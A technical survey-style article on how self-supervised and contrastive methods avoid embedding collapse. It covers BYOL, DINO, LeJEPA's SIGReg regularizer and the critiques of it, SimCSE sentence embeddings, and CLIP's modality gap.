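Batch normalization subtracts each coordinate's batch mean and rescales the result, so an image's embedding depends on the other images in the batch. Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020) proposed that this dependence was BYOL's hidden source of contrast. On STL-10, BYOL reached 57.7% accuracy with batch normalization in the projector and predictor. Without it, accuracy was 28.3%, about the same as for an untrained network, and the average cosine similarity between embeddings of different images was 0.9999. Layer normalization, which treats each image separately, did not help.

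Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, confirmed that deleting every batch normalization layer without replacing them reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%. But they reached 73.9%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary BYOL, by replacing those layers with group normalization and weight standardization, neither of which compares images. They also reached 65.7% by using batch statistics once, to set the scale of the initial weights, and then training without any normalization. They concluded that batch normalization mainly compensates for poor initialization.

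SimSiam's results also suggest that batch normalization is not what prevents collapse. SimSiam reached 34.6% accuracy without batch normalization in its projector and predictor, so it did not collapse, and it did collapse with batch normalization when the stop-gradient was removed. Imbue also acknowledged that a different optimizer or weight decay restored some learning in its own experiments.

BYOL therefore does not need batch normalization to avoid collapse, but batch normalization can still act as repulsion. Zhang and colleagues found that a final batch normalization layer prevented collapse with a plain squared-distance loss, even without a predictor or stop-gradient. The layer did not prevent collapse with cosine similarity. They suggest this is because scaling the embeddings to length one brings back the common mean that batch normalization had removed.

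### Poor minima without collapse

Avoiding collapse does not guarantee useful embeddings. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (Pokle, Tian and colleagues, 2022) studied this on synthetic data made by combining a few hidden features, which made it possible to check whether an encoder had recovered those features. The views were copies of each data point with random entries masked.

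In their simplest case, each input contains one feature. They proved that the contrastive loss is lowest only when each output of the encoder responds to exactly one feature. The non-contrastive loss has infinitely many other minima. For example, an encoder that maps two features to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) has the same non-contrastive loss as one that maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no term in the loss compares the two features.

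Training did not reliably avoid these minima. Pokle and colleagues matched each true feature to its closest encoder unit and reported the lowest cosine similarity among these matches. It rose from about 0.7 to 0.87 when the model had a linear predictor and started near the correct solution. It fell during training without the predictor, and the encoder also failed to recover the features when it had a predictor but started from random weights. When simplified versions of SimCLR and SimSiam were trained from random starts, the lowest similarity was 0.57 to 0.90 for SimCLR and 0.37 to 0.47 for SimSiam, depending on how many features each input contained.

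This standard is stricter than a linear probe, since a linear classifier can separate (0.6, 0.8) from (0.8, 0.6). The encoders also had only one or two layers. BYOL was more accurate than SimCLR on ImageNet, so deep networks with nonlinear predictors seem to avoid the worst of these minima, although no theorem guarantees that they do.

### Centering and sharpening in DINO

DINO (Caron et al., 2021) has a moving-average target but no predictor. Its networks end in a softmax over many outputs, like a classifier with unnamed classes. The *teacher*'s weights are a moving average of the *student*'s, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for another view of the same image.

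This set-up can collapse if the teacher puts all the probability on the same output for every image, or if it spreads the probability equally over all outputs for every image. DINO counters the first with *centering*, which subtracts a running average of the teacher's scores so that no output can dominate for all images. It counters the second with *sharpening*, which divides the scores by a low temperature to concentrate the probability on a few outputs.

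Suppose there are three outputs, and the teacher's scores are (1.1, 0, 0) for image A, (1, 0.1, 0) for image B and (1, 0, 0.1) for image C. The scores differ only slightly between images, and the first output always has the highest score. The table shows the resulting targets, using a temperature of 0.04 with sharpening and 1 without it.

| Operation | Target for A | Target for B |
|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 |
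| Sharpening only | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Both | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.86, 0.07 |

Centering alone leaves the targets nearly uniform, and sharpening alone makes them identical. Together, they turn a small difference between the images into a large one. Zhang and colleagues describe centering as an explicit version of the mean removal they found implicit in SimSiam.

### The spreading term in DINOv2

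DINOv2, from 2023, added explicit repulsion. For n normalized embeddings in a batch, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\min_{j\neq i}\|z_i-z_j\|\right)$$

The term depends only on the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour, and halving that distance doubles the repulsion. The loss is −0.35 for four points evenly spaced around a circle, but infinite for two opposite clusters of two coincident points each. The term therefore rules out such clusters, which mean removal does not. It comes from a standard estimator of entropy, which links it to the uniformity term in InfoNCE.

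Like InfoNCE at a low temperature, the term most strongly pushes apart the pairs of images most likely to show the same kind of thing. DINOv2 limits this harm by giving the term a small weight, which it can do because its other mechanisms already prevent complete collapse.

Large encoders still used these techniques in 2025. Meta's DINOv3, with about 7 billion parameters, kept the moving-average teacher and the spreading term. Meta's video encoder, V-JEPA 2, combined a predictor and stop-gradient with a moving-average target. LeJEPA, also from 2025, uses neither a stop-gradient nor a moving average.

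## LeJEPA and the dispute over which distribution embeddings should follow

The methods described so far mostly add enough repulsion to prevent collapse and let training determine the final distribution. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead chooses the distribution in advance. It argues that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, and its loss pushes them towards one. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the embedding of one view from the embedding of another.

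Balestriero and LeCun assume that nobody knows during training which tasks the encoder will later be used for. They therefore look for the embedding distribution with the best worst-case performance across tasks.

### Equal variances and linear probes

For linear probes, they analyse *ridge regression*, which fits coefficients β to the labels y and penalizes large coefficients:

$$\min_\beta\;\|y-Z\beta\|^2+\gamma\|\beta\|^2$$

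Z has one embedding per row, and γ sets the strength of the penalty, which biases the coefficients towards zero. If s is the sum of the embeddings' squared coordinates along a principal direction, the penalty removes a fraction γ/(s + γ) of the true coefficient in that direction. This fraction is largest where the embeddings vary least. When the variances are unequal, a task that depends only on the direction with the least variance therefore has more bias than it would if the same total variance were spread equally.

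Without the penalty, the coefficients are unbiased, but label noise still makes them vary between training sets. If the noise has variance σ², the variances of the coefficients add up to σ² times the sum of 1/s over all directions. For a fixed total variance of the embeddings, this sum is smallest when every direction has the same s.

The table gives the bias at γ = 10 and the variances at γ = 0, both for 100 embeddings in two dimensions and σ² = 1.

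| | Variances 1 and 1 | Variances 1.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias if the task depends on the first direction | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Bias if the task depends on the second direction | 9.1% | 50% |
| Total variance of the coefficients | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Average variance of the predictions | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The bias result relies on what is assumed about tasks, because unequal variances help if the task depends on the direction with the larger variance. Equal variances would also be better on average if tasks were equally likely to depend on any direction, but this may not be true of real tasks.

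The variance result is weaker than it looks, because predictions for new inputs from the same distribution are equally variable in both cases. The coefficient for the weak direction is very uncertain, but it multiplies small numbers.

### From equal variances to a Gaussian

The results for linear probes involve only the covariance matrix, so they favour any distribution with equal variances. The case for a Gaussian comes from nonlinear probes. One of these predicts the label at a point q by averaging the labels of all training embeddings within a radius r. If the embeddings are denser on one side of q, that side supplies more neighbours and skews the average. For small r in d dimensions, the resulting bias is approximately

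$$\text{Bias}(q) \approx \frac{r^2}{d+2}\left(\nabla\eta(q)\cdot\nabla\log p(q)+\tfrac12\Delta\eta(q)\right)$$

Here η is the function the probe has to learn, and p is the density of the embeddings. The first term grows with the slope of η and with how quickly the density changes. The second term depends on the curvature of η.

Balestriero and LeCun then average the squared bias over all points and over many possible tasks. The density affects the result through its *Fisher information*:

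$$J(p)=\int\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2\,p(z)\,dz$$

For a given covariance matrix Σ, J(p) is at least the trace of Σ⁻¹, and only a Gaussian reaches that minimum. For a given total variance, the trace of Σ⁻¹ is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction, so the isotropic Gaussian minimizes J(p). For kernel regression, another common probe, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case bias.

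Clusters make J(p) large because the density changes quickly at their edges. In one dimension, a standard normal distribution has J = 1, while two equal clusters with the same overall variance, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, have J of about 11. Yet a probe trained to tell the two clusters apart will almost never make a mistake, since the label changes only in the nearly empty gap between them. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that η is typically just as steep inside a cluster as between clusters, and equally likely to slope in any direction. The conclusion therefore depends on tasks being unrelated to the clusters in the data, which is rarely true of image classification.

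LeJEPA's target, an isotropic Gaussian, is close to the uniform distribution on a sphere that Wang and Isola derived. The Gaussian's directions are uniformly distributed, and in d dimensions almost all its points lie about √d from the origin. In 256 dimensions, the lengths average 16 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

### SIGReg, step by step

Comparing two distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions takes far more samples than a batch contains. *Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization* (SIGReg) instead makes many one-dimensional comparisons. This relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if their projections onto every direction are identical. Each training step has five parts:

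1. Draw M random directions of length one. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024, with new ones at every step.
2. Project the N embeddings in the batch onto each direction, which gives N numbers x₁, …, x_N per direction.
3. Compute the *empirical characteristic function* of these numbers. This is the average of e^{itx}, or equivalently the average of cos(tx) plus i times the average of sin(tx), at 17 values of t between −5 and 5.
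4. Compare it with e^{−t²/2}, the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley statistic.
5. Average the statistic over all M directions.

The statistic for one direction is

$$T = N\int\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{itx_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

The final factor gives less weight to large values of t. The table shows the characteristic function at two values of t, and T divided by N, for three sets of projections.

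| Projections | t = 1 | t = 2 | T/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly standard normal | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| All at 0 (collapse) | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

The middle row has mean 0 and variance 1, so a penalty on variance alone would not detect a problem. Balestriero and LeCun show that if the statistic compared only the mean and standard deviation, LeJEPA would become a form of VICReg as the number of directions grew.

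LeJEPA also considers comparing higher moments, such as skewness, but no finite set of moments identifies a distribution, and the gradients of high moments can become very large. Other tests require sorting the projections, which is awkward when a batch is spread over several processors. The characteristic function is a simple average, and its gradients are bounded.

### The full loss and its results

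The attractive term is the squared distance between each view's embedding z_v and the mean μ of the image's *global* views, which are large crops. The other views are smaller crops. For V views, the loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|z_v-\mu\|^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$$

with the first term averaged over images and SIGReg averaged over views. The single weight λ is 0.05 by default. LeJEPA has no predictor, stop-gradient or teacher network.

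LeJEPA's headline result is 79% accuracy on the ImageNet linear probe with a ViT-H/14, a very large vision transformer. The smaller ViT-L reached 77.1%, and ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network, reached 78.5%. DINO had reached 78.2% with a much smaller ViT-B, so the case for LeJEPA rests more on simplicity than on accuracy. With the same loss, about 50 architectures reached between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with accuracy, so it can be used to compare training runs without labels.

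These results do not directly test the theory. The theorems concern the vectors that the probe receives, which are normally the representations, but SIGReg acts on the embeddings, which come after the projector. Isotropic embeddings do not guarantee isotropic representations. Good accuracy also does not show that training reached the target distribution.

### Weak gradients near collapse

Balestriero also co-wrote *VISReg*, which identifies a weakness in SIGReg, whose gradient vanishes as the embeddings collapse. Near collapse, the characteristic function is approximately 1 − t²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of projections centred on zero. SIGReg therefore depends on σ², so its gradient with respect to the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to σ. Dizayee found the same problem when VICReg's penalty acted on the variance instead of the standard deviation.

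VISReg's variance term, (1 − σ)² for each coordinate, still pushes σ toward 1 when σ is close to zero. Its shape term divides out the scale, projects the embeddings onto random directions, sorts the projections, and compares them with the values expected from a standard normal distribution.

The difference was often small. On Galaxy10, a set of about 17,700 galaxy photographs, SIGReg reached 80.50% and VISReg 80.51%, and neither collapsed. On ImageNet, both reached 75.6% with a ViT-L after 100 epochs. The weakness may still matter early in training. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026) avoided the usual gradual increase in learning rate because, in their experience, it let the attractive term collapse the embeddings before SIGReg took effect.

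### Missing dimensions that SIGReg does not detect

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg is too weak to enforce its target and that the target conflicts with attraction.

One experiment tested how well SIGReg detects lost dimensions. Batches of 256 embeddings were placed in random subspaces of a 64-dimensional space, then moved within each subspace to make SIGReg as low as possible. SIGReg was also computed on 1,000 batches drawn from a true 64-dimensional Gaussian. A low-rank batch passed if its value was below the 95th percentile of the Gaussian batches.

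Every rank-48 batch passed, with lower values than any of the true Gaussian batches. Even at rank 32, with half the dimensions missing, 90% of batches passed. Using more projections did not help, but SIGReg rejected the rank-48 batches when each contained 1,024 embeddings.

The explanation lies in how much the variance differs between directions. Suppose the embeddings spread evenly over r of the d dimensions, with total variance d. Along a random direction, their variance is 1 on average, but it differs from one direction to another. The variance of these differences is

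$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

For d = 64 and r = 48, this is about 0.010. However, the measured variance of a true Gaussian sample also fluctuates around 1, with a variance of about 2/N for N samples, or 0.0078 for 256 samples and 0.0020 for 1,024. The effect of the missing dimensions is therefore about as large as the sampling noise with 256 samples and five times as large with 1,024. Neither quantity depends on the number of projections, so adding projections only measures the same ambiguous batch more precisely.

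The same reasoning explains how a low-rank batch can score better than a true Gaussian one. With LeJEPA's weighting, the expected value of SIGReg for true Gaussian samples is about 1.06 at any batch size, all of it from sampling noise. Optimizing a batch can remove much of this noise by spacing the points more regularly than random samples, but the mismatch from the missing dimensions remains and adds roughly 0.12 × N × 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)).

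| Rank | Batch size | Mismatch from missing dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 256 | 0.31 | All pass |
| 32 | 256 | 0.94 | 90% pass |
| 48 | 1,024 | 1.25 | Rejected |

The batches pass SIGReg when the mismatch is below 1.06. For a fixed fraction of missing dimensions, the mismatch shrinks as the total number of dimensions grows. In 256 dimensions, Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg accepted a batch with 75% of its dimensions missing.

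Balestriero and LeCun had addressed the separate concern of whether a limited number of projections could cover a high-dimensional space. In their experiments, 16 directions redrawn at each step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. That result does not help here, because the limit comes from the batch size.

Even if SIGReg fails as a pass-or-fail test, it can still push embeddings towards equal variances over thousands of training batches, if only weakly, because its expected value is higher for low-rank embeddings. Das and Chaudhari's training runs are consistent with this. They measured the *participation ratio*, the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, which equals d when all d variances are the same. For 64-dimensional embeddings trained with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio rose from 22.6 at epoch 40 to 40.0 at epoch 200. With their own regularizer,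 it was 49 to 53 from epoch 40 onward. The attractive term also affects the variances, so SIGReg's weakness may not be the only reason for its low ratio.

### Why attraction makes ambiguous embeddings shorter

In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari show that attraction works against this. If all the views of image i have length ρ_i, the attractive term is proportional to

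$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$$

where D_i measures how much the directions of the image's views disagree. For a given set of lengths, the sum is lowest when the images with the most disagreement have the shortest embeddings.

Suppose one image has a disagreement of 0.1 and another 0.4, and the available embedding lengths are 15 and 17. Giving the longer embedding to the first image gives a total of 17² × 0.1 + 15² × 0.4 = 118.9, while giving it to the second gives 138.1. Disagreement tends to be high for ambiguous images, such as those of partly hidden objects. Their embeddings tend to lie in particular directions, between the centres of classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

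Das and Chaudhari found that, in encoders trained with SIGReg, embeddings within a class were shorter on average when they were further from the class's mean direction or when the image's views disagreed more.

To find out whether the dependence is useful, they built a stricter regularizer with three penalties. One compares the lengths with those of an isotropic Gaussian, and another does the same for the cosines between images. The third penalizes any dependence between length and direction. They trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-100 for 100 epochs and averaged three runs:

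| Regularizer | Linear probe accuracy | Measured dependence |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Stricter regularizer | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Stricter regularizer without the independence penalty | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the Gaussian target more strictly raised accuracy by 1.1 points, which supports the claim that SIGReg is too weak and is mild evidence in favour of the target itself. Dropping the independence requirement added another point, which suggests that full independence is too strict.

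The size of the conflict is less clear. In 256 dimensions, the squared lengths of vectors drawn from an isotropic Gaussian vary by only about 9%, so reassigning them usually changes the attractive term by a few percent. Some of the last gain may come from having one fewer penalty competing with attraction.

The paper's title also overstates the disagreement about isotropy. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions of the embeddings each have the right distribution, the variance must be nearly equal in every direction, even if length and direction depend on each other. In 256 dimensions, the average squared coordinate in every direction lies between 0.88 and 1.12. Their preferred target therefore nearly satisfies the conditions of the linear-probe results, but it departs from the exact Gaussian that the theorem for nonlinear probes requires.

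### PolarReg and the choice of weight

The two papers also differ on how sensitive LeJEPA's performance is to its weight λ. Balestriero and LeCun describe performance as stable across values of λ. Das and Chaudhari point out that accuracy in the original ImageNet-100 experiments varied by up to 7.7 points with λ, and that the best λ depended on other settings, such as the number of views.

Das and Chaudhari designed PolarReg to need less tuning. At each step, it sorts the lengths of the embeddings in the batch and assigns each one a target length from the Gaussian distribution. It also finds a small rotation for each image that brings the cosines between images closer to those of uniformly spread directions. The target length and the rotation together give a target for every embedding, and the regularizer is the squared distance to that target. Gradients do not flow through the target. PolarReg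 has two step sizes, which Das and Chaudhari kept the same in every experiment.

They compared it with earlier methods on ImageNet, using a ViT-L:

| Method | 100 epochs | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 75.6% | – |
| VISReg | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | 77.2% | 78.8% |

PolarReg took 86 epochs to match the accuracy VISReg reached after 400, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. It used VISReg's training settings without further search, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement. With a ViT-B, it reached 76.7% after 400 epochs, below DINO's 78.2%.

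With PolarReg, the length of an embedding also measures confidence. A linear probe on the ViT-B correctly classified 76.7% of all validation images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings. Forcing length to be independent of direction could remove some of this information.

### LeJEPA outside photographs

*LeCellModel* (2026), from a different group, applies LeJEPA to gene expression in cells. It reports that training was less stable and results were worse with VICReg's regularizer than with SIGReg. This supports constraining more than the variances and covariances of the embeddings, at least for gene expression data.

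Kulczykowski and Łabędzki trained encoders on about 2.9 million molecules and tested them on predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. They scored each encoder by how often it ranked an active molecule above an inactive one. A probe on the frozen LeJEPA embedding scored 0.788, compared with 0.665 for an untrained encoder. This advantage mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network on the labelled data. On an antibiotic task, fine-tuning the pretrained network gave a significant gain on one train-test split, but not when they pooled five splits.

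Performance on the HIV task also levelled off at about 16 to 32 effective dimensions, although the embedding had 128. The task may need no more than that, or training may not have put useful information in the rest.

Matching an isotropic Gaussian perfectly would not settle this question, because SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of embeddings but not which input maps to which embedding. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves that text embeddings can approach an isotropic Gaussian while the embedding of a context contains almost no information about the text that follows it.

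### The preference for equal-sized clusters

Real data often contain a few common classes and many rare ones. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), published three years before LeJEPA, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues argued that many self-supervised methods are poorly suited to such data because they tend to learn features that divide the data into groups of similar size.

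Assran and colleagues connect the losses to *k-means*, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters to minimize the squared distances to the cluster centres. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, because splitting a large cluster shortens the distances for more points than separating out a small one. They proved that a simplified VICReg with a large attraction weight reduces to k-means with an added constraint on the centres. The result extends to SimCLR when the two losses are equivalent. SwAV explicitly requires clusters of equal size.

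To test the effect, they trained encoders on ImageNet with each batch drawn from either 960 classes or only a few. The smaller number was eight for SimCLR and two for VICReg and Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a clustering method. In both cases, every image was equally likely to appear over the whole training run. They also tested MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, and data2vec, which uses a teacher network. Neither of these two methods computes a repulsive term from the batch.

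| Method | Change in ImageNet accuracy with few classes per batch |
|---|---|
| VICReg | −17.7 points |
| MSN | −17.7 points |
| SimCLR | −11.2 points |
| data2vec | −0.8 points |
| MAE | −0.1 points |

When a batch contains only two classes, the repulsive term has to spread out images of the same class, which rewards features other than class. Accuracy at estimating distances in a scene changed little, so the encoders seem to have learned lower-level features instead. But each batch contained equal numbers of images from its few classes, so the experiment shows the effect of few classes per batch more directly than the effect of rare classes.

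A more realistic test used iNaturalist, a collection of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some of which appear far more often than others. Assran and colleagues modified MSN so that it could favor clusters of unequal size. The first two rows below show encoders trained on iNaturalist, and the last shows a larger encoder trained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size. All accuracies are for classifying iNaturalist species.

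| Training data | Target for cluster sizes | Accuracy with equal sizes | Accuracy with this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | True class sizes | 29.1% | 32.1% |
| iNaturalist | General power law | 29.1% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet | General power law | 41.9% | 22.0% |

Assran and colleagues did not test SIGReg, but its target could create a similar preference. Consider a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 that only separates a class making up 1% of the data from the rest. It must put the rare class at 9.95 and everything else at −0.10. Along that coordinate, T/N is 0.40, almost as high as for complete collapse, compared with 0.11 for a coordinate that splits the data in half. However, SIGReg projects onto random directions, which mix this coordinate with all the others, so the penalty would be far weaker in hundreds of dimensions.

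The evidence on SIGReg and imbalanced data is mixed. The VISReg paper includes tests on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with many rare classes. SIGReg reached 32.00% accuracy, slightly below VICReg at 33.08%. VISReg reached 32.11% with its default weights and 35.14% with more weight on the term that makes the distribution Gaussian. Accuracy on the rarest classes also rose, from 8.52% to 9.40%. If the Gaussian target were the main problem on imbalanced data, enforcing it more strongly should have lowered accuracy.

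## Sentence encoders and image-text models

Most of the encoders described so far started from random weights and learned from pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. Sentence encoders usually start from a trained language model, and sentences have no obvious equivalent of cropping. In image-text models, a positive pair is an image and its caption, and separate networks encode the two.

### Why language-model embeddings crowd together

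Language models such as BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, tend to produce *anisotropic* embeddings. These lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity.

The average cosine c between randomly chosen embeddings equals the squared length of their mean. If c is 0.5, at least half of the embeddings' total squared length lies along one shared direction. At t = 2, the uniformity loss is at least −4(1 − c), which is −2 when c is 0.5. Evenly spread embeddings have a loss of almost −4.

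Many explanations of anisotropy start from word frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) credits Mu and Viswanath with showing in 2018 that the shared directions in word embeddings mostly encode how common a word is. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) lists the gradients of rare words among the proposed causes. At each training step, a language model lowers the score of every word that did not occur, which pushes the vectors of rare words in much the same direction.

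A cone can also form without uneven word frequencies. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found an average cosine of 0.99 in an image network with random weights, and cones also appeared when the inputs were pure noise. The nonlinear layers are largely responsible. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the opposite vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Liang and colleagues proved that a random layer with ReLU usually raises the cosine between two vectors, and stacking layers narrows the cone further.

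### SimCSE and dropout

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) uses contrastive training to spread out BERT's embeddings. It encodes each sentence twice with *dropout*, which sets a different random 10% of the network's internal values to zero on each pass. The two resulting embeddings differ slightly and form a positive pair. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives, and the loss is InfoNCE.

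The standard test is semantic textual similarity (STS), in which people rate how similar two sentences are. A model's score is 100 times the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of its embeddings. The table shows development-set scores on one such dataset, STS-B.

| Difference between the two copies | Score |
|---|---|
| Different masks, 10% dropout | 82.5 |
| Different masks, 50% dropout | 71.0 |
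| One word deleted, plus dropout | 75.9 |
| No dropout | 71.1 |
| Same mask for both copies, 10% dropout | 43.6 |

In the last two rows, the two embeddings are identical, so their similarity is always 1 and the loss contains only repulsion. Gao and colleagues measured alignment and uniformity every ten steps, using sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar. Uniformity improved greatly in every version they plotted. When the two embeddings were identical, alignment became much worse on these pairs, even though the training pairs were perfectly aligned. With ordinary dropout, alignment stayed steady. Deleting a word improved alignment, but uniformity improved less and the final score was lower.

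BERT's pretraining provides good alignment from the start, so dropout only has to preserve it while the repulsion spreads the embeddings. Pretraining may also explain why training without dropout still gave 71.1, whereas Wang and Isola's randomly initialized STL-10 encoder did barely better than chance when its loss had no attractive term. The much lower score with a shared mask is harder to explain. Each sentence may have had its own mask, which would have let the encoder separate sentences by their masks instead of their meanings.

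On seven STS datasets, SimCSE raised the best previous average for unsupervised BERT-base models from 72.05 to 76.25. BERT's embeddings scored 56.70, below the 61.32 from averaging older word vectors. Flow and whitening, two methods that spread out BERT's embeddings after training, reached about 66. They improved uniformity but worsened alignment.

A supervised version scored 81.57, compared with the previous best of 79.39. Its positives are pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, and its hard negatives are sentences written to contradict the first. Adding these negatives raised the STS-B development score from 84.9 to 86.2. Few of them should be false negatives, because people wrote the contradictions deliberately. False negatives are the main danger when a low temperature concentrates repulsion on near neighbours.

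Gao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the repulsion evens out the embeddings' singular values. Their proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products by the sum of the matrix's entries, and training lowers this sum. But for m sentences with positive dot products, the sum is always at least m and the largest eigenvalue can never exceed m, so the bound cannot show that the eigenvalue falls. The measured singular values did become more even, which is better evidence for the claim.

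### Better scores with worse uniformity

In *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings*, Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2022) trained one network on SimCSE's sentence task and on a similar task with 30,000 ImageNet photographs unrelated to the sentences. Another version used speech recordings instead of photographs.

| Training data | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| Sentences only (SimCSE) | 76.25 |
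| Sentences and images | 77.50 |
| Sentences and audio | 77.85 |

The gain from images persisted over five random seeds: the average score was 76.96 with images and 75.74 without. With the supervised version of SimCSE, images and audio each added only about 0.3 points.

Both additions improved alignment but worsened uniformity. Images gave better alignment than audio, but worse uniformity and a slightly lower score. Some of the improvement in alignment may reflect crowding, since distances between matching pairs shrink when all distances do. But shrinking every distance equally would leave a rank correlation unchanged, so the relative positions of the sentences must also have improved.

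### Text encoders since 2025

Recent text-embedding models still vary widely in how close together they place their embeddings. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) encoded every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as if it were a sentence. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 for gte-small and 0.51 for jina-embeddings-v3, so their uniformity losses on these inputs cannot be lower than about −0.85 and −1.98, respectively. Ordinary sentences may be more spread out.

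Contrastive training does not always reduce anisotropy. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared word embeddings in versions of the language model Llama. Unsupervised contrastive training lowered the average similarity between embeddings the most. A version that combined supervised contrastive training with attention to words on both sides had the highest average similarity. In its deeper layers, words from the same sentence became increasingly similar, which can happen because a loss that separates whole sentences does not have to separate the words within them.

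More even embeddings are not always better. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the best degree of isotropy seems to depend on the task, and that recent models vary it with the prompt. *Predict and Reconstruct* found that adding an embedding-prediction loss to a small word-prediction model improved uniformity on film reviews from −0.05 to −0.16, but linear probe accuracy was 67.6% with the loss and 68.7% without it. Both encoders were close to collapse, with average cosines of roughly 0.96 and 0.99, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-spread embeddings.

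### The gap between images and captions

CLIP trains its image and text encoders with InfoNCE in both directions, to match each image to its caption within the batch and each caption to its image. For zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog".

CLIP's objective pulls matching images and captions together, but Liang and colleagues found that the model puts images and captions in completely separate regions of the sphere. This *modality gap*, the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding, is 0.82. They found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and proteins.

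CLIP's repulsion acts only between images and captions. It never directly compares two images or two captions, much like the InfoNCE runs with two networks that beat separate losses on BookCorpus. A simple arrangement shows why such a loss can tolerate a gap. Give every image an extra coordinate h and every caption −h, and shrink the rest of each embedding so that its length stays one:

$$x_i=(\delta w_i,\;h),\qquad y_j=(\delta v_j,\;-h),\qquad \delta^2+h^2=1$$

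Here w_i and v_j are unit vectors that carry the content. The similarity is

$$x_i\cdot y_j=\delta^2\,w_i\cdot v_j-h^2$$

The constant −h² is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax. The gap therefore only multiplies the similarities by δ², which is equivalent to raising the temperature from τ to τ/δ². CLIP learns its temperature during training and ends at 0.01. If its gap had exactly this form, h would be 0.41 and the effective temperature 0.012, so the gap would hardly change the loss even though it looks large on the sphere.

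### Proposed causes

Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to initialization. Two randomly initialized encoders produce different cones, even when they process the same data. In their experiments, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 afterwards. When they first rotated the text embeddings to nearly close the gap, training widened it from 0.04 to 0.75. Initialization therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can also create one.

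Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain how an initial gap persists. Let S_i be the total softmax share that all the images give to caption i. If the images and captions form two tight clusters separated by a vector g, the force on caption i along the gap is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{1-S_i}{2}\,g$$

with g pointing from the captions to the images. A caption slightly nearer the images than the others gets more than its share, so S_i exceeds 1 and the caption moves back. One farther away moves forward. The S_i always average 1, so these forces even out the captions' positions along the gap without moving the group as a whole. Once every S_i is close to 1, attraction and repulsion cancel along the gap, and training aligns the pairs only in the other directions.

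This account does not explain the gap that grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Liang and colleagues point to low temperature and mismatched pairs. They shifted CLIP's trained embeddings and found that at τ = 0.01 the loss was lowest at the original gap, while at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered the loss. Fine-tuning at τ = 0.1 or 1 also greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a simulation with six pairs, a gap no longer lowered the loss at low temperature after they removed two pairs whose images were closer to each other's captions than to their own.

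In the arrangement above, if a wrong caption's content is 0.1 more similar to the image than the right caption's content, the loss at τ = 0.01 is about 10 without a gap and 8.3 with a gap of 0.82. This suggests that mismatches matter because the gap reduces the loss from confident mistakes. CLIP could also reduce this loss by learning a higher temperature, so this is at most a partial explanation.

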